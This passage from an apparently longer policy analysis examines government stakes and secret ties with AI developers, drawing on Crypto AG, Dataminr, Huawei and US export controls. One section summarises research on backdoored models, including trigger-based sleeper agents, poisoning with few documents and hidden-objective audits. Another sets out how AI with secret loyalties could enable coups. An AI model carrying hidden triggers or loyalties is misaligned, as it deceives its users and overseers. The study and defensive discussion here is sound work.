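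The strongest evidence for her view is that OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third group might too, perhaps in another country. But a short pause could still be useful. If a Chinese team would need two years to make the discovery alone but only two weeks with stolen notes, a developer with poor security might help its adversary by continuing. If the team needed only two months anyway, a longer pause would mostly deprive defenders of information. Nobody outside the companies and the government has enough information to estimate how much time stolen notes would save.

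Some advocates of strong encryption also support careful disclosure. Mallory Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Knodel adds that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break the encryption people use, and that rumours had exaggerated the danger. Rumours are also a reason to avoid very long silences, since they spread more easily when officials explain nothing.

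The public warning improved security. Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sped up their moves to stronger encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to convert their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. But if the discussions began in summer, several months passed before most organisations heard that they should hurry. Some of that time may have gone into checking the discoveries and preparing instructions, though outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was necessary.

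The NSA is considering sweeping restrictions on how AI companies study cryptography, according to The Jerusalem Post. Researchers might need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see any significant finding first. Governments rarely use clearances to restrict theoretical science. The reporters could not determine whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

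Learning of a weakness before the public does would help the NSA protect American systems. But the agency also breaks foreign codes, so it could benefit if the weakness stayed secret and unrepaired, even though that would leave ordinary people exposed. An independent body could decide when the developer may warn the public, so that the NSA is not left to judge its own conflict of interest.

Government shares in the companies would have made little difference to any of this. The companies told the government about the weaknesses voluntarily, and the NSA reportedly got the pause by asking for it. A government board observer might have heard about the discoveries earlier, though, and a company might find it harder to refuse a request from one of its owners. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected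 or held back several, so the secrecy covers pre-release testing as well as cryptography.

### What a stock-market listing adds

A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors far more about its finances and risks than a private company does. Anthropic (2026) submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June that only regulators could read, published a version on 26 October and listed its shares in November. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the published version disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic also told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan. Once listed, companies must file accounts every quarter and report important events in between.

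These rules are less useful for finding a state investor. An American prospectus must name anyone who owns more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares. That requirement would not cover a holder of exactly 5 per cent, the stake that Altman suggested giving to the government, although a gift worth tens of billions of dollars would be hard to hide. It would also not cover a small undisclosed investment by In-Q-Tel.

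Non-voting shares also fall outside the threshold. The October version of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of these shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Anthropic names no state investor on the cover, although Qatar's wealth fund and Abu Dhabi's MGX had joined earlier funding rounds. According to the filing, the founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes in ordinary shareholder decisions, so they could outvote a government that bought every other voting share. A separate trust can elect most of the directors, and neither the founders' share nor the trust's shares carry any claim on profits.

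Anthropic included the Pentagon among the risks it described to investors, and the Pentagon's past use of Claude on classified systems is public knowledge. But SEC rules prohibit companies from including classified information in their filings, so investors also cannot conclude that a company has no classified projects just because its prospectus mentions none.

Section 13(b)(3) of the US Securities Exchange Act makes a further exception for national security. It frees American listed companies from their usual duties to keep accurate books and maintain accounting controls when they act on a written directive from the head of a federal agency, issued under the president's authority. The directive must set out the specific facts that justify it and expires after a year unless the agency renews it. Each October, the agency head must send the congressional intelligence committees a summary of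 all such directives.

Suppose an intelligence agency pays a listed developer $300 million for a secret model. Under a directive, the company could record the payment with a misleading description without breaking its duty to keep accurate books. The separate laws against fraud would still apply, so the company would not have general permission to deceive shareholders. But investors might not notice the payment, since $300 million would be less than 2 per cent of, for example, Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

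In 2006 President George W. Bush gave the Director of National Intelligence the power to authorise these directives. The present director, Jay Clayton, is a former head of the SEC. No public evidence shows that an AI developer has received such a directive. The requirement to inform Congress does not extend to investors.

A listed company can also delay news of a cyberattack. It must normally report a serious attack within four business days of deciding that investors would consider it important, but the attorney general can postpone the report if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The delay could give investigators time to track someone who had stolen model weights, though shareholders would meanwhile trade without knowing that the company had lost its most valuable property. None of these exceptions requires the government to own shares.

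### Could closed ties help a few people seize power?

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a country. In the past, people who wanted to seize power illegally needed help from many soldiers, police officers and civil servants, any of whom could refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would no longer need their consent.

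An essay by Davidson and colleagues describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone at a developer could build secret loyalties into a model before an army or ministry adopts it. A group could also gain exclusive access to AI abilities, such as planning, weapons design or hacking, that its opponents cannot match. To reduce these dangers, the essay proposes rules against using AI for coups, checks for hidden loyalties and wider sharing of information about what models can do.

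Closed ties between officials and one developer would make it easier to keep such abilities exclusive. Suppose an agency receives a powerful model six months before anyone else, under a contract that forbids the developer from revealing what the model can do. Judges, opposition politicians and rival developers would not know what to look for. If the agency also asked for a version with fewer restrictions, only a few employees might understand which requests that version would carry out. A public stake could increase the secrecy by giving both sides a financial reason to protect the company's lead, but the early access and the special version would come from the contract rather than the stake.

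Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private developers could not keep their secrets from China and that the state would have to take a leading role. He trusted courts, laws and the constitutional chain of command more than any company's internal rules. This is a serious reply to Davidson and his co-authors, because a chief executive could still misuse a powerful model if the state were left out. But courts and legislators can restrain officials only if they know what those officials are doing, and secret cooperation between an agency and a developer makes that less likely.

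Competition among developers currently gives some protection, because a dangerous capability is harder to keep exclusive when competitors may discover it too. Several developers have models of similar ability, and the Pentagon announced in June that it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune. This protection would weaken if one developer moved far ahead or if every developer reported its discoveries to the same few officials, as the NSA's proposed first look would require. A 5 per cent stake would not itself let a president order a company to support a coup, so restrictions on shareholding would address only a small part of the problem.

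Sharing capabilities more widely increases the risk of theft, because anyone with access to the weights could steal them. But overseers do not need the weights. Cleared members of Congress from both parties could receive test results, and judges could review secret orders without learning how to run the model. The securities-law exception already provides part of a template for this oversight. It requires the government to put its directive in writing, justify it with specific facts, renew it every year and report it to Congress. The NSA is not known to have met any of these conditions when it asked developers to pause their research.

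## Would customers and governments abroad trust a state-backed AI developer?

Many foreign customers would probably keep using an AI developer after another government took a small stake in it, provided its models were good and better than the alternatives. Governments buying for sensitive work are harder to reassure. They have excluded foreign suppliers on suspicion alone, usually because of a company's home country rather than its shareholders.

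### How two spy agencies came to own Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss maker of cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only someone with the right secret setting can read them. Customers trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. Dover and Aldrich, in *Cryptography and the Global South*, trace its hidden history to a dinner in Washington in 1951. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed with the American codebreaker William Friedman to sell his most advanced machines only to countries that Washington approved. Other countries would get older, weaker ones. The United States would compensate Hagelin for lost sales with up to $700,000 at the start and further payments each year.

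In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought Crypto AG for about $5.75 million. Each held 50 per cent from 12 June, according to Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines. A law firm in Liechtenstein registered the ownership. The company had bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates, so the owners could stay anonymous. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) reports that Crypto AG sold 51 million Swiss francs' worth of equipment in 1975 and that the two agencies split the profits. After the Cold War the German government lost its enthusiasm, and the BND sold its half to the CIA for $17 million. The CIA remained the sole owner until 2018.

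The machines produced weaker ciphers than the customers expected, sometimes because the key was shorter, but they did not secretly transmit their keys. In the simplest attack, a codebreaker tries every possible key, and each binary digit missing from the key halves the work. Suppose a ministry believes its key has 64 binary digits, but the machine in effect uses only 40. A computer that tries a billion keys a second would need up to 585 years for the longer key and up to about 18 minutes for the shorter one. Computers in the 1970s were much slower, so the agencies also benefited from knowing exactly how each machine worked.

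More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's equipment, including Iran, Saudi Arabia, Argentina and Italy, as did the Vatican. China and the Soviet Union did not. During the Iran hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981, the head of the NSA could answer about 85 per cent of President Carter's questions about what Iran's leaders were thinking. But anyone skilled enough to find the equipment's weaknesses could exploit them. Dover and Aldrich report that Soviet intelligence also read Crypto AG traffic, including messages from the Greek ambassador in Lebanon.

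The Americans could influence Crypto AG's products without owning the company. Hagelin made his agreement with Friedman 19 years before the sale, and the NSA designed the inner workings of a machine that Crypto AG released in 1967. A foreign customer who checks only a supplier's list of shareholders could therefore miss this kind of influence.

### What the Swiss found, and who paid for it

The secret leaked many times. An American journalist named the company in a book in the early 1980s, and President Reagan publicly cited intercepted Libyan messages in 1986, yet governments kept buying the machines. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a salesman who knew nothing of the scheme, and held him for nine months, after which he took his suspicions to the press. By 1996 Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia had cancelled or suspended their contracts. The full story came out only in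 February 2020, when German, Swiss and American journalists reported on a 96-page CIA history of the operation.

The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel) then investigated, and reported in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company. The service gathered technical details so that it could read messages from the weak machines itself, later with American consent. The committee considered this legal but held the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what the company did. It also criticised the service for not telling any defence minister before Viola Amherd, who held the post during the inquiry. However, Swissinfo reported that one committee member, Philippe Bauer, called the eavesdropping a service to the country because it had helped when Libya held Swiss hostages.

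Crypto AG had already split up in 2018. Its managers took over the Swiss business, now called CyOne, and the Swedish entrepreneur Andreas Linde bought the international business, which he named Crypto International. In December 2019 the Swiss economics ministry suspended the successor companies' general export licences. In June 2020 the government put off decisions on individual sales while prosecutors investigated. Crypto International dismissed 70 employees, and its owners said in a statement carried by Swissinfo that the government had deprived the company of its livelihood. By June 2021 the company had left its old factory, according to Crypto Museum's *Crypto International AG*.

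Crypto International's customers apparently did it less damage than the Swiss government did. Foreign governments, some of them in the EU, kept ordering after the scandal, according to the company's owners in Swissinfo's *Crypto International blames Swiss government for imminent demise*. The owners had reason to blame officials, but the parliamentary committee also concluded that the suspension was unjustified and that the long delay probably breached good faith. By the time prosecutors had closed their investigation and the government wanted a quick decision on 15 pending sales worth 7.9 million francs, most of the staff had gone.

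Crypto AG is a poor analogy for ordinary venture investing. The CIA and West Germany's BND owned all of it, could decide what its engineers built and hid their ownership from almost everyone. In-Q-Tel's stakes are small and mostly public, and they don't give it that kind of control. The case better shows how much a government can gain from a trusted foreign supplier, and how long it can keep the arrangement going.

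### Twitter cuts off the spy agencies

Dataminr, a New York company, was a more ordinary investment. It scanned every public Twitter post for early signs of attacks, disasters and other news, then alerted its customers. US intelligence agencies got access after In-Q-Tel invested, according to eWeek. Dataminr alerted them to the Paris attacks of November 2015 as soon as they began, and to the Brussels attacks the next March ten minutes before news outlets reported them.

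The Intercept's *In Undisclosed CIA Investments, Social Media Mining Looms Large* (2016) revealed in April that In-Q-Tel had secretly invested in Dataminr. Less than a month later, The Wall Street Journal reported that Twitter had made Dataminr stop serving the intelligence agencies after about two years. Twitter reportedly feared "seeming too close to American intelligence services". It said publicly that it had never allowed anyone to sell its data to governments for surveillance.

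The agencies lost a source of early warnings. John Brennan, then CIA director, told a Senate committee that the agency would have to find other ways to get the same insight. Wieczner (2016) recounts in *CIA Director Is ‘Disappointed’ in Twitter and Dataminr* that critics called Twitter hypocritical because the Russian state broadcaster RT still had access.

Twitter owned about 5 per cent of Dataminr, the same share that OpenAI has suggested giving to the US government. But Twitter was able to end the intelligence agencies' access because it supplied the posts, without which Dataminr had little to sell. In-Q-Tel's stake could not prevent this. A state-backed AI developer might meet similar resistance from a company it depends on, such as a foreign publisher that licenses articles for training and does not want readers to associate it with spies.

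Dataminr lost little in the long run. It soon sold the FBI a service on terms that forbade using it to "investigate, track or surveil" Twitter's users, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI now has access to data that Twitter refused to hand over*. In December 2016 Twitter (2016) told the American Civil Liberties Union that Dataminr would also end direct access for fusion centers, where American police and federal agencies share intelligence. Twitter therefore objected to surveillance as well as to particular customers. In August 2026 Dataminr announced a five-year Pentagon contract worth $318 million.

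### Suspicion was enough against Kaspersky, Huawei and Zhipu

Western governments have restricted several Russian and Chinese technology companies without publicly proving that their governments had misused the products.

| Company | What officials feared | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software | Russia could force it to spy through software that can read almost any file | The US removed it from federal computers from 2017 and banned new sales in 2024 |
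| Huawei, a Chinese maker of network equipment | China could use it to spy on or disrupt phone networks | Britain ordered operators in 2020 to remove it from 5G networks by the end of 2027 |
| Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer | Its research helps China's military | The US restricted exports to it in January 2025 |
| DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer | User data could reach the Chinese state | Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices in early 2025 |

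The closest thing to public evidence against Kaspersky was a set of 2017 press reports that Russian hackers had used its software to find secret NSA files on a contractor's home computer. Kaspersky admitted that its software had copied the files but said the company had deleted them without sharing them. It later moved much of its customers' data to Switzerland and let officials inspect its code. The United States still banned sales of its software because the company remained subject to Russian law.

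Britain went further in checking Huawei. From 2010 a special centre examined the company's equipment under British government supervision. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious engineering flaws, which British security officials did not attribute to the Chinese state. The inspectors also had trouble confirming that the code they examined was the code running in the phone networks. Britain allowed Huawei a limited role in January 2020, but reversed the decision in July after American sanctions threatened the company's supply of chips. Years of inspection had not earned enough trust to outweigh the effect of the sanctions. Ministers estimated that removing Huawei's equipment would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two or three years.

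The US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, saying that the company advanced China's military modernisation, but published no detailed evidence. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. American companies need a licence to export to Zhipu, but the restriction does not stop a bank in Malaysia from using Zhipu's models.

State shareholdings explain little of the distrust of Chinese and Russian technology companies. Huawei says its employees own it, and Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices more than a year before China's national AI fund became a registered shareholder. Officials worried mostly about what Chinese or Russian law could make a company do. By the same reasoning, a government that distrusts the United States already has grounds to avoid OpenAI. A 5 per cent federal stake would mainly give that government another convenient argument,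 rather than create a new danger. Allies might react more strongly to a stake, since they have so far assumed that American developers mostly make their own decisions.

### Why a buyer cannot easily check a model

An AI model could serve a foreign government in at least two ways. The company that runs it could pass on what customers type, or the model could be designed to give bad answers in certain situations.

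A government can obtain a foreign customer's data without tampering with the model. When a ministry uses a model on the developer's computers, the developer normally has to process the ministry's questions in readable form. Under a 2018 law called the CLOUD Act, American courts can order US companies to hand over data stored abroad, whether or not the government owns shares in them. A customer can avoid most of this risk by running a model on its own isolated computers, but only if the developer releases or licenses the weights.

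Deliberately bad answers are harder to rule out. Engineers can read a model's weights but cannot easily tell from them what the model will do. Testing can also miss the problem. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences, and a tester who tried a million every second would need around ten billion years to try them all. The tester could start with likely triggers, such as the name of a ministry, but could not be sure of finding the right one.

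Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that such behaviour can survive standard safety training in the largest models they tested. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour with a secret trigger, may not need much poisoned training data. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor that only made models produce gibberish. The number of documents needed was about the same for models of very different sizes.

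Testing also has a theoretical limit. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that someone who trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its answers will find. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure. It does not show that anyone has done this to a large language model, but it means that passing every practical test cannot prove that a model has no backdoor.

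Detection has nevertheless improved, especially for people who can look inside the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model as an ordinary customer would, failed. In early 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models, which also requires access to the weights.

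*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, is more relevant to the fear about state-backed developers. The researchers built 56 models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, including secret geopolitical loyalties. Their automated investigator worked best with tools that needed only the models' answers, which is encouraging for customers who don't have the weights. But its success varied widely depending on how the models were trained, and a government that wanted to hide something would presumably choose a training method that made it hard to detect.

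In all these experiments, researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so nobody knows how well the methods would work against a skilled intelligence agency. Swiss authorities struggled to establish whether Crypto AG's cipher machines had been tampered with, though the machines were far simpler than a frontier model. After the company's former head of research warned the federal police in 1977, army signals specialists eventually obtained one of the machines from a neighbouring country. They found that its circuits did not match the user manual, but could neither prove nor rule out tampering.

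GPDel assumed that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to Switzerland, partly because Swiss officials could check the equipment or influence its design. GPDel concluded that the federal government could not responsibly buy encryption from foreign suppliers. Few countries could avoid foreign suppliers of AI, because few have their own developer near the frontier.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

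In June 2026 foreign customers learned of a simpler risk, that Washington could cut off their access to an American model. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably separate its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

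Officials worried about jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety rules. Anthropic replied that the problem was minor and that rival models shared it, according to DW. The department later authorised release to certain trusted partners, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions.

Allied governments had reason to feel singled out. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, so they could look for security flaws. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the June order also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, who would use such a model to protect hospitals and power grids. DW describes allies as stunned by an American "kill switch". The order came just before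 a G7 summit, where the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly urged governments to form a US-led coalition on AI rules, chips and access to models.

The restrictions lasted only 18 days, but Washington could impose them again. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) argues that the threat of immediate export controls makes the government's voluntary pre-release review not fully voluntary. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the United States will offer different countries different versions of the same model and reserve the strongest abilities for some of them. Hagelin's agreement with Friedman sorted Crypto AG's customers in much the same way. Customers offered an openly weaker model would at least know what they were getting and could look elsewhere.

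The US government had announced no stake in the company when it took these steps. A stake might even have made officials more cautious, as it might have in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* (Harvey, 2026) reports that senior officials had discussed taking stakes in AI companies before they issued the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed it, reportedly wanted a sovereign wealth fund to hold the shares. A foreign ministry could reasonably wonder whether the next order would protect security or pressure a company that refused to hand over equity. No public evidence shows that officials used the June order to apply such pressure.

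### Would a stake help governments reach agreements on AI?

State ownership could make it easier to hold a government to its promises. If the United States agreed with other countries to limit a dangerous kind of AI research, and then owned half of each leading developer, it could hardly claim to have no influence over them. A board seat might also let US officials notice a breach early.

The legal gain would be small, though. Owning a company does not automatically make a state responsible for what the company does. Under principles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the company must usually be exercising public powers or acting on the state's instructions or under its control. A passive 5 per cent stake would meet none of those conditions. A treaty can make a state responsible even if it owns no shares. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, makes each country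 responsible for its private companies' activities in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. An AI agreement could use the same rule.

Owning shares in an AI developer could also make a government's safety tests less believable abroad. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models weaker and less secure than leading American ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The findings may well have been right, and CAISI described its methods. But if the government had held shares in OpenAI at the time, it would have stood to gain from its own testers' poor rating of a competitor. Chinese officials would have dismissed the report anyway, but officials in Brazil or Indonesia, who might have taken it seriously, would have had a good reason to hesitate.

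State ownership would weaken trust in favourable test results more than in unfavourable ones. If a developer told CAISI that its new model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, and CAISI agreed, other governments that allowed the model on that basis would be trusting a government that earned money from each sale. Separating the testers from the officials who manage the shares would help, but customers and governments abroad would find it hard to confirm that the separation worked in practice.

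Nuclear inspection suggests a way for other countries to check a state-backed AI developer's claims. Many nuclear plants belong to states, but other countries do not rely on the owners' assurances about where the uranium goes. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN-linked body, measure and count the material themselves. Several governments could similarly test AI models together, with each country free to run its own trials. Testing a model's answers would be easier to arrange than inspecting its weights, because developers do not want to give copies of the weights to many governments. Joint testing would also do little to reveal secret research on undeclared models.

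A stake could also make Washington a less convincing leader of the coalition that the AI executives wanted at the G7, because smaller members would be accepting rules on chips and model access from a country that owned part of the main suppliers. They might still join, since membership could be their best protection against a repeat of what happened in June.

### Buyers who do not seem to mind

Much of the evidence suggests that foreign customers tolerate a supplier's ties to a government if they want the product enough. Militaries in 18 countries, including 15 NATO members, use Dataminr's alerts, according to company figures in Intelligence Community News' *Dataminr launches First Alert Advanced*. Breaking Defense's *Dataminr AI tech to go live on NATO Maven system* (2026) reports that NATO was adding the service to a system made by Palantir, and that Dataminr's chief executive described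 NATO as the company's second-largest customer. These buyers are close military allies of the United States, so Dataminr's connection to the CIA may reassure them as much as it worries them.

Palantir's early backing from the CIA was well known, but in November 2023 England's health service awarded a group led by the company a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to connect hospital data, despite objections from doctors and privacy campaigners. But in December 2025 the magazine Republik reported that a Swiss army assessment had advised against Palantir's software, partly because the United States might gain access to sensitive data.

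Chinese AI models have spread despite the official warnings. CAISI itself reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025. Most of those users only had to download a free file and kept their data on their own machines, so this growth is weaker evidence of trust than the same growth in paying customers would be. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have Gulf state funds among their shareholders, have also kept attracting foreign customers.

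Some of Crypto AG's customers may have made a similar calculation with more at stake. Dover and Aldrich think Argentina's government probably realised the Americans might be reading its messages but worried more about Chile. Pakistan was more afraid of India. Argentina's calculation failed in 1982, when it went to war with Britain over the Falkland Islands and the agencies passed its messages to the British.

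A ministry can limit the harm from trusting the wrong AI supplier by using more than one. It might use an American model to summarise public documents and a weaker model on its own computers for diplomatic messages. If the US government then cut off access to the American model, or a hidden fault was discovered in it, the ministry would lose some convenience, but its diplomatic messages would remain secret.
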